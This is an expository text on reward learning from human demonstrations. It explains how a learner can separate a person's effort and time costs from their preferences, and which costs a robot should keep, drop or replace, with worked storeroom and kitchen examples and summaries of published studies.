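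Small changes in effort give poor estimates. With fifty boxes carried by hand and fifty by cart, the slope of 1 has a standard error of about 0.23. If the cart had reduced the gap only from 3 to 2.5, the standard error for the same number of boxes would be about 0.86, which is almost too large to tell whether the person minded effort. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when two settings are too alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour become large errors in the reward, even if the settings determine the reward in principle.

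Two settings also can't show whether the log-odds follow a straight line. If the effort cost grows with the square of the effort, the far shelf's extra cost falls from 15 squared units by hand to about 1.7 with the cart. A line through the same two log-odds then has an intercept of −1.25 instead of −2. The experimenter can decide between the linear and squared models by having deliveries arrive midway between the shelves, so that both take the same effort. The linear model predicts that the person will use the near shelf for 12% of boxes, and the squared model predicts 22%. This third setting is the most useful because choices between equally easy options show the preference without any model of effort.

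Apart from effort, the cart must change nothing that matters to the person. For example, someone who enjoys pushing it may take the long way for fun. Any drawback that is the same in both settings ends up in the intercept. Suppose the far shelf takes longer to reach, with or without the cart, and the extra time lowers its value to the person by 1. An estimated preference of 2 for the far shelf then means that, leaving time aside, the person values it 3 more than the near one. To separate the preference from the effect of time, the experimenter has to vary time independently of effort.

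People may also take a while to respond to a change in effort. A learner would have underestimated the effort costs of the walkers who kept their usual step rate in an exoskeleton even though it took more effort. An experimenter who brings in a cart should let the person get used to it before counting boxes.

### Change the stakes

An experimenter can also keep the effort fixed and change what the outcome is worth. Money is convenient because its amount is known. If the experimenter offers the person 50 cents for each box on the far shelf, and the person then uses both shelves equally, the near shelf's lead of 1 is worth 50 cents to them. This sets a scale, but it doesn't separate effort from preference, because either could have produced the lead.

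To separate effort from preference, the experimenter has to measure the cost of effort alone. Suppose a person would put a box on a far shelf instead of a near one if paid an extra 50 cents. The same person wants $1.50 to push the box the same extra distance along a corridor, where its final position doesn't matter. The extra effort of using the far shelf therefore costs $1.50. Since 50 cents is enough to make the person switch, they must value having the box on the far shelf $1 more than having it on the near one.

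DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *What Motivates Effort?*, measured how effort responds to pay. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair of presses. The pay rate varied between groups.

| Pay for points | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 1 cent per 100 | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 | 2,175 |

In the model, a worker speeds up until the effort cost of one more point equals the pay for it plus s, the point's value to the worker apart from pay. This s corresponds to the task reward. It must be above zero because workers pressed the keys even when they were unpaid.

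The estimate of s depends heavily on the assumed shape of the effort cost. Raising the pay from 1 cent to 10 raised the score by only 7%, so the cost of an extra point must climb very steeply. The averages imply that s is about 0.00007 cents per 100 points if that cost climbs as a power of the score, with a power of about 33, and about 0.0003 cents, nearly five times as much, if it climbs exponentially. The group on 4 cents doesn't help distinguish the two curves, because both predict a score of about 2,116, close to the real 2,132. The three paid groups in the table all averaged above 2,000, so estimating s from them means extending the curve down to the unpaid group's average of 1,521.

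Paying people can also change how they see a task. Another group in the same experiment, paid 1 cent per 1,000 points, averaged 1,883 points, well above the unpaid group, despite the common worry that a token payment spoils goodwill. People who tidy their own homes may react differently from online workers who expect to earn money. Money also means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so we can use these prices to compare one person's wants with each other, but not with another person's.

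Often nobody can change the stakes, and the analyst has to rely more on the model. Rawat and Rust cite Denmark, where the tax on new cars has been high for so long that past changes reveal little about the effects of a lower tax. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate other rates. Such a forecast is only as good as the assumed form of the preferences, and the same is true for a learner that has never seen the person with a cart.

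### Compare what people do with what they say they like

A person can judge a finished outcome without producing it. The experimenter shows the person photographs of a box on each shelf and asks which they would rather find. Answering doesn't require carrying the box, so with β = 1 the person should choose the far shelf 88% of the time. The log-odds of the far shelf are 2 in the answers and −1 in the person's own behaviour, and the difference of 3 is the effort cost.

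This subtraction is correct only if β is the same for both kinds of data, and people usually judge more reliably than they act. If β were 2 for the photographs, the log-odds would be 4, and a learner that assumed β = 1 would overestimate the effort cost as 5. But a difference in β can't reverse a preference. If the answers favour the far shelf and the actions favour the near one, random error alone can't explain the difference.

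Many learners fit a single reward to both demonstrations and comparisons. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) first use demonstrations to estimate roughly what the person wants, then ask the person to compare trajectories. Demonstrations and comparisons each have their own β but share reward weights. The model has no term for a cost that affects only the demonstrations.

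In the storeroom, a shared reward produces a compromise that matches neither source. With β = 1 for both sources and as many answers as boxes, the learner estimates that the far shelf is better by 0.3. With a hundred boxes and only ten answers, it estimates that the near shelf is better by 0.7. A learner that fits both values of β instead relies on one source and sets β to 0 for the other. It relies on the photographs when the numbers are equal, and ranks the shelves correctly, but with a hundred boxes and ten answers it relies on the boxes and gets the ranking wrong.

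The solution is to use the same θ for both sources but subtract λE only in the model of the demonstrations. The answers then determine θ, which leaves λ to be determined from the demonstrations.

Palan and colleagues expect answers to preference questions to reflect what people want more accurately than demonstrations do, because choosing is easier than steering a robot and because people respond to the robot's own behaviour. In their study, fifteen people taught a seven-joint robot and rated the method combining demonstrations with preference questions as better than standard IRL at learning what they wanted. The study didn't measure effort, so the improvement may have come from correcting for clumsy steering rather than for effort.

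People's actions can also differ from their judgements for reasons other than effort. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites work suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Driving gently takes no more exertion than driving aggressively, so an effort cost can hardly explain this difference, and a learner that attributed all of it to effort would be wrong. People may be in a hurry when they drive themselves, or may not trust the car.

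Answering a robot's questions also takes effort. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that asks whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour, which few people could answer. Their method favours questions the person will find easy, and stops asking when an answer is worth less than the trouble of giving it. If the questions are too hard or too many, the person may start answering carelessly to save mental effort.

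Judgements can also depend on what people believe the robot will do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), using clips of a simulated self-driving car. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious.

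People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. Dandekar and colleagues removed many of the original 259 participants, mostly through quality checks, leaving 46 in each group. They also counted only answers given with extreme confidence. So the experiment shows that beliefs can influence judgements, but it doesn't reliably estimate how large that influence usually is.

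In the storeroom, a person who thinks the robot drops things may ask it to use the near shelf, and the learner may infer that the person likes boxes there. Photographs of boxes already on the shelves should reduce this problem. The driving clips, by contrast, showed an action in progress, and the instructions encouraged people to think about how the car would learn from their answers. Even with photographs, a person may imagine having to fetch the box later, so effort can still affect the answer.

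### Read effort already spent as evidence of value

Effort can also help a learner, because someone who works hard to get something probably values it. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* that people understand each other this way from childhood, by assuming that everyone weighs rewards against costs.

Even infants seem to infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they will make to reach it. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants an animated character that would jump a higher barrier to reach one target than to reach another. When the character could choose freely between the targets, the infants looked longer if it went to the one it had done less to reach, which the researchers interpreted as surprise. This is evidence about how people reason,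 but it doesn't show how often that reasoning identifies a person's values correctly.

The softmax model can quantify this evidence. Suppose the learner knows that λ = 1 and compares the hypothesis that the person in the storeroom prefers the far shelf by 2 with the hypothesis that they prefer the near shelf by 1. The first predicts that a box will go to the far shelf 27% of the time, and the second predicts 1.8%, so a single box on the far shelf favours the first by about 15 to 1. A box on the near shelf favours the second by only 1.3 to 1, because both hypotheses predict that most boxes will go there. One box on the far shelf is therefore stronger evidence than nine on the near shelf.

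Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, apply the idea to a robot that has never seen the person act. The robot enters a room and treats the room's condition as the result of what the person, Alice, has been doing there. If it finds a basket of apples near a tree, Alice must have made the effort to pick them, so she probably wants apples. If a vase is intact on a route she often takes, she must have been walking around it. Dust on the vase is much weaker evidence, since it settles whatever Alice wants.

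The method searches for the reward that makes the room's current state most probable. For each candidate reward, it computes how a person who chooses actions by softmax would have behaved over a fixed number of past steps, then sums the probabilities of all histories that end in the current state. This requires the robot to know exactly how actions change the world and which features of the room might matter. Shah and Krasheninnikov tested the method only in small grid worlds.

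The evidence is weak where Alice would have had no reason to go. If half the convenient routes across a room run through the vase, someone who doesn't care about it has about a one in a million chance of leaving it intact after twenty crossings. If only one route in a hundred does, the chance is 82%, so an intact vase is almost no evidence that Alice cares about it. Shah and Krasheninnikov demonstrate this failure with a vase far from Alice's usual path.

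The value the robot should infer also depends on how much effort Alice thought she was making. If she expected the apples to be easy to reach, the robot will overestimate how much she wants them. If she enjoys climbing trees, it will bring her apples when she would rather have picked them herself.

A lack of effort is much harder to interpret. Shah and Krasheninnikov note that if Alice's room is messy, the reward their method infers will not encourage cleaning. That reward depends only on features of the room and has no term for exertion. Alice may not care about the mess, or she may want a tidy room but be too tired to clean it, in which case she would want the robot to do it.

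## Which costs the robot should keep, drop or replace

A robot that tidies for Alice can ignore her tiredness, but her behaviour may also reflect costs the robot should account for. She may hurry the cooking so dinner isn't late, or close drawers slowly to avoid waking a child. Even if her effort and time costs are estimated correctly, the designer has to decide which of them the robot should act on.

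### Who bears the cost

The decision depends on who would bear the cost if the robot did the task.

| Who would bear the cost | Examples | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because only the demonstrator bore it | a sore back, boredom, hard thinking | Drop it |
| The robot, in its own amount | energy, wear, time it could spend on other jobs | Replace the person's figure with the robot's |
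| The person, whoever acts | a late dinner, noise, a scratched floor | Keep it |

The owner pays for the robot's electricity and repairs, so these costs matter to a person too. But their size depends on the robot's motors, so it can't be inferred from the demonstrator's movements.

A demonstrator's hurry can belong in any row of the table. Suppose the demonstrator's time cost is κ = 1 for each minute of washing up. Boredom accounts for 0.6 and the delay to dinner for 0.4, because the cook is waiting for the pans. A robot doesn't get bored, but while it washes up it can't do other jobs, which its owner would value at 0.1 a minute. The robot's κ should therefore be 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

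Suppose a more careful way of washing takes 5 minutes longer and prevents damage worth 3. With the person's κ of 1, the extra time costs 5, so the robot would rush and break things. With the correct κ, the extra time costs 2.5, so the robot would wash carefully. If the designer dropped the person's entire time cost, leaving a κ of 0.1, the robot would accept a method that took 20 minutes longer for the same benefit, because it would count the delay as 2 when the true cost is 10.

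A learner that sees the person only while the cook is waiting can infer only the total cost of 1. On evenings when nobody needs the pans, the cost is just the 0.6 for boredom, so a learner that sees both kinds of evening can separate the two costs.

### Whether a dislike of effort is a real preference

One can argue for keeping even the effort cost. A dislike of stairs affects a person's choices as consistently as a liking for clean cups, and people give up money and good outcomes to avoid exertion. A designer who removes the effort cost is deciding which of the person's wants count, and could use the same reasoning to remove a wish for quiet. People also enjoy some kinds of effort. Someone who kneads bread by hand for pleasure would lose something if a robot took over.

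The argument against keeping the demonstrator's effort costs is that people mostly dislike their own exertion rather than exertion in general. Someone who leaves cups on the landing to avoid climbing the stairs has no objection to a robot climbing them, and gains nothing if the robot leaves the cups there too.

Under both arguments, the dislike is real, but they differ on whether it applies when someone else does the task. A designer can test this by asking the person to choose again, with the same outcome but someone else doing the work. If the person's choice changes, the cost came from doing the task themselves.

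Even when the robot does the task, its work can create effort for the person later. Suppose a box is worth 2 more to the person on the far shelf than on the near one, before counting the effort of fetching it again, which is 3 units greater from the far shelf. With λ = 1, if the person fetches half the boxes, the expected extra effort is 1.5 per box, so the far shelf is still better by 0.5. If they fetch every box, the near shelf is better by 1. If the robot also does the fetching, it should ignore this effort and use the far shelf.

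### Drivers who prefer a different driver

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people's preferences change when they no longer do the task themselves. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session they rode as passengers in a simulated self-driving car, which drove in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recorded steering so that the students wouldn't recognise their own driving. They scored each style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at junctions.

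As passengers, people preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 participants preferred someone else's style on at least one of the four driving tasks. But the test used about 60 data points from those 15 people, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value implies. The difference was significant on two tasks, and on another the average preferred style was more aggressive than people's own.

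Asking people whether a car should drive as they do would have given a misleading answer. On each task, at least 80% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but about half failed to identify which style actually was closest.

Effort can hardly explain the change. Basu and colleagues point to earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. Trust may matter too. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* reports that the preferred style depends on trust in the car and on the traffic situation. So there is some evidence that preferences depend on who acts, but it concerns control and trust, not effort. A designer who corrected the drivers' demonstrations only for effort would still build a car that was too aggressive for its passengers.

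### Replacing the effort weight

The cursor example shows how to replace an effort cost. The person removed half the remaining error at each step, which gave them an effort weight of r = 2 when the weight on error was q = 1. Suppose the robot's effort weight is 0.1. The share K that it should remove then satisfies

K²/(1 − K) = q/r = 10,

which gives K ≈ 0.92. From an error of 8 cm, the robot leaves 0.7 cm after one step and less than a millimetre after two.

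The robot's total cost depends on which effort weight its designer uses for planning. The following totals assume a starting error of 8 cm and weight the robot's effort at its true value of 0.1.

| Effort weight used for planning | Error removed per step | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the person's) | 50% | 87.5 |
| 0.1 (the robot's) | 92% | 69.9 |
| 0 (effort dropped) | 100% | 70.4 |

For a robot that moves easily, dropping the effort cost is nearly as good as replacing it. Dropping it raises the robot's total cost by less than 1%, while keeping the person's effort weight raises it by 25%. But a weak, battery-powered arm with an effort weight of 5 should remove only 36% of the error per step, which is less than the person does. Planning with no effort cost would more than double the arm's total cost, from 179 to 384.

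To set the robot's effort weight, the designer needs to value error and the robot's effort in a common unit, such as money. If the owner would pay 1 cent to be rid of a squared centimetre of error for one step, and each squared centimetre of correction costs 0.1 cents in electricity and wear, the weight is 0.1. The designer can't get this figure from the recording of the person, because it measures the importance of error only against the person's own effort.

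The robot also has to plan with its own physical limits. Removing 92% of an 8 cm error means moving more than 7 cm in one step. If its motors can move it only 3 cm per step, the formula gives the wrong plan even though the weight is right.

### When a small effort cost is useful

A designer whose robot runs on cheap electricity might want to set the effort weight to zero. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) examined how an effort term affects a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. They trained more than 500 policies. The rewards combined a bonus for finishing the task, a penalty for distance from the target and a penalty for effort.

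Even without an effort penalty, the bonus and the distance penalty together gave nearly perfect success when the arm's task was to press the button that matched a displayed colour. But with some versions of the distance penalty, the arm pressed the red button with the back of the finger or hand and often needed several attempts. This habit disappeared as the researchers raised the weight on one of the effort measures. An effort penalty can help because many movements press a button, and the bonus alone rewards awkward and neat ones equally.

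An effort weight that was too large hurt performance more than leaving out the effort term. At weights above 10, the arm couldn't complete the button task with three of the four effort measures, and with some measures it didn't move at all. In a typing test, the arm made errors on up to 10% of characters without an effort term and up to 20% with one. Selder and colleagues recommend starting without an effort term and adding one if the movement is unstable, such as when the arm trembles. They were trying to imitate human movement, so the weights that worked for this arm are little help in choosing weights for a robot's motors.

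Imitating how the demonstrator moves can help a robot save energy. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, first train a robot on the task reward alone to see how well it can perform. The robot then learns to imitate demonstrated movements while keeping its task performance above a set fraction of the best it has achieved. If performance drops below that, the method puts more weight on the task. On a real four-legged robot, the method reduced mechanical energy by 14.5%.

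In simulation, a humanoid trained with a large fixed weight on imitation failed on stairs and stepping stones because its demonstrations came from flat ground. The adjustable weight avoided this failure. So a designer can keep some of how a demonstrator moved, as long as the task takes priority. But Wen and colleagues wrote the task reward by hand. A learner that infers the task reward from the same demonstrations has no independent way to judge whether imitation is harming the task.

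### Rewards that leave out actions

A state-only reward can drop effort without measuring it only if the reward comes from something other than the person's choices. When a learner fits such a reward to those choices, the effort cost shows up as a false value for places, as it did with the near shelf, because the reward has no term for actions.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, use the number of steps left in a demonstration. Their method works as follows:

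1. Treat the last state of each demonstration as the goal, and give a state with n steps left the value δⁿ. With δ = 0.95, the goal is worth 1, a state ten steps earlier 0.60 and a state twenty steps earlier 0.36.
2. Train a neural network to predict these values from the state alone.
3. Let the robot practise, and reward each step by the increase in predicted value.
4. Find stretches of the robot's own path that start and end in states where the network is confident, and fill in the values between them by interpolation.
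5. Retrain the network with these values and repeat.

An earlier version of the method, without the interpolation, pushed the values of all the robot's own states towards zero. This discouraged the robot from trying shortcuts that the demonstrator never used. The increases in value along any path from start to goal add up to the same total, so without discounting, the rewards don't favour a short path. Discounting favours short paths because it makes later increases worth less.

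Li, Jain and colleagues tested the method on demonstrators who couldn't use all of the robot's abilities. In a grid world, the demonstrator moved only along rows and columns and took 32 steps to reach the goal. The robot, which could also move diagonally, averaged 25.2 steps. The other methods they tried all averaged more than 32 steps.

The paper also tests the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cube. People gave the demonstrations in simulation, using a game controller that moved the arm along one axis at a time. A policy that directly imitated the demonstrations took 100 seconds on the real arm, while the new method took 12. The paper calls this ten times faster, but the ratio is closer to eight.

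In a maze, the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the robot's acceleration and averaged 264 steps. Li, Jain and colleagues tested whether the earlier method with a penalty for every step would do as well as interpolation.

| Method | Average steps in the maze |
|---|---|
| Earlier state-only method | 112 |
| The same with a penalty of 0.001 per step | 112 |
| The same with a penalty of 0.01 per step | 111 |
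| The same with a penalty of 0.1 per step | 119 |
| New method with interpolation | 101 |

None of the penalties performed as well as the new method. But the earlier method had already cut the demonstrator's 264 steps to 112, so interpolation accounts for only a small part of the total gain in this maze.

Time penalties can also encourage a robot to fail. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and takes 50 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. Success then earns 1 − 5 = −4. If dropping the object ends the attempt after five steps, failure earns −0.5, so the robot will learn to drop it. A designer who gives a robot its own time penalty has to make sure that failing early doesn't earn more than succeeding.

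### Effort that remains in a state-only reward

Values based on the number of steps left still depend on the demonstrator's route and pace. Suppose someone five steps from the goal rests for ten steps. The method counts the place as fifteen steps from the goal when they first reach it, and gives it a value of 0.46 instead of 0.77. A robot that doesn't need to rest may then avoid a good place.

A detour has a similar effect. If a person carrying a heavy box takes a long ramp instead of the stairs, the demonstrations provide values for places on the ramp but not on the stairs. Interpolation can correct this if the robot happens to try the stairs and reaches a place at the top that was in the demonstrations.

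If the person chose a destination to save effort, the robot can't correct that choice through practice. The person in the storeroom puts 73% of boxes on the near shelf, so 73% of the demonstrations would mark that shelf as the goal. With practice, the robot would put boxes there faster, but they would still be in the wrong place.

Li, Jain and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the demonstrator reaches the correct goal and does as well as the controls allow. The game controller limited people however hard they tried, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about effort. They show that a robot can avoid copying a demonstrator's limitations when the demonstrator reaches the correct goal, but they don't test whether it can recover a goal that the demonstrator gave up to save effort.

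The method also requires a task with a clear end state. It suits picking up a cube better than stirring a sauce or keeping a house quiet, where success depends on the whole process.

### Working faster than the demonstrator

People who control a robot remotely tend to work slowly, so researchers who train robots by imitation have a practical reason to discard the demonstrator's pace. *AdaTempo* (2026) divides the remedies into those that speed up the robot as it works and those that alter the demonstrations before training.

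The right remedy depends on why the operator was slow. *VOLT* (2026) attributes the slow pace to caution, since experts want to avoid mistakes. It labels each part of a demonstration as either safe to speed up or needing the original speed, for example during grasping or insertion. But Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, found that operators in a standard set of simulated tasks were slow throughout. Their speed far from an object was 0.88 to 1.33 times their speed near it. This is evidence that the operators were not cautious only during the difficult parts, though they may have been cautious the whole time.

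Simply doubling the speed often fails. One reason, according to Li, Liu and Zhao, is that the robot's controller can move the hand at most 5 cm along each axis per command. If a researcher merges two consecutive commands of 3 cm each, the training data record a 6 cm movement but the robot stops at 5 cm, so the policy is trained on a position that the robot doesn't reach. In a task of moving a can, policies trained at 1.5, 2 and 3 times the original speed succeeded 87%, 60% and 1% of the time.

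The researchers' own rule merges commands only while the total stays within the limit. The more cautious version, which merges at most two commands, sped up the can demonstrations by a factor of 1.25, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 92% at the original pace. In the hardest task, hanging a tool on a frame, it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 16% at the original pace and 0% when the researchers doubled the speed throughout. This is a practical example of replacing a cost, because the robot's pace comes from its own controller rather than from the person. But all the experiments were in simulation, and success meant only that the robot finished the task.

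Other papers report larger gains. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) reports policies that run up to three times faster while still completing their tasks. *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached four times the demonstrators' speed in simulation and 3.2 times on real robots. The system slows down for critical actions, which it recognises from complicated movements or from the gripper opening or closing. Without this adjustment, success on precision tasks fell by up to 31%.

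The system reached its top speed on real robots when wiping a board, but it succeeded in only 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 9 of 10 for a simpler fast method that took about four seconds longer. Arachchige and colleagues suggest that their stiff, accurate controller couldn't adjust to sustained contact with the board at the higher speed. In simulation, faster movement could throw the can out of the work area. On real robots, common failures during fast execution included dropping fruit and hitting other cups.

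A success measure that records only completion misses some of this harm. *SpeedTuning* (2026) trains a separate policy to choose the robot's speed, using a reward that balances speed against success. Its task reward depends only on whether the robot completed the task. With such a reward, a plate that reaches the rack with a new chip counts the same as one that arrives intact.

### Caution that looks like effort

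If a learner mistakes a person's caution for a dislike of effort, replacing the effort cost will remove the caution as well.

Suppose someone carries a tray of glasses across a kitchen in T seconds. Assume that the effort cost and the expected cost of breakage both fall as 1/T³, as squared force does. The total cost is a/T³ + κT, where a combines effort and breakage. Suppose κ = 1 and comes entirely from people waiting for their drinks, so the robot should keep it. If the person minimizes the total cost by taking 2 seconds, a must be about 5.3.

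Suppose a robot's effort cost is a twentieth of the person's. If the learner attributes all of the person's a to effort, the robot's a is 0.27 and it will cross in 0.95 seconds. But if half of the person's a came from the risk of breakage, the robot's a should be 2.8 and its best crossing time is 1.7 seconds. Crossing in 0.95 seconds would then raise the expected cost of breakage to more than nine times what the person accepted.

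Watching the person carry plastic cups of the same weight would reveal the mistake, because the cups take the same effort to carry but don't break. Watching them carry more glasses would not. If they carry the cups in 1.68 seconds, half of a was caution. If they still take 2 seconds, a was all effort, unless they are slow with every tray out of habit. The same method works for noise, by comparing how someone closes drawers when a child is asleep and when the house is empty.

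Until someone has made such a comparison, the designer has to choose without knowing why the person was slow, and crossing too fast can lose more than crossing too slowly. If the slowness was all effort, a robot that keeps the person's 2-second pace loses 0.8 compared with the best it could do. If half the slowness was caution, a robot that crosses in 0.95 seconds loses 2.0, while one that keeps the person's pace loses only 0.1. If these are the only two possibilities and the only two paces available, the robot should keep the person's pace whenever the chance that half the slowness was caution is above about 29%.
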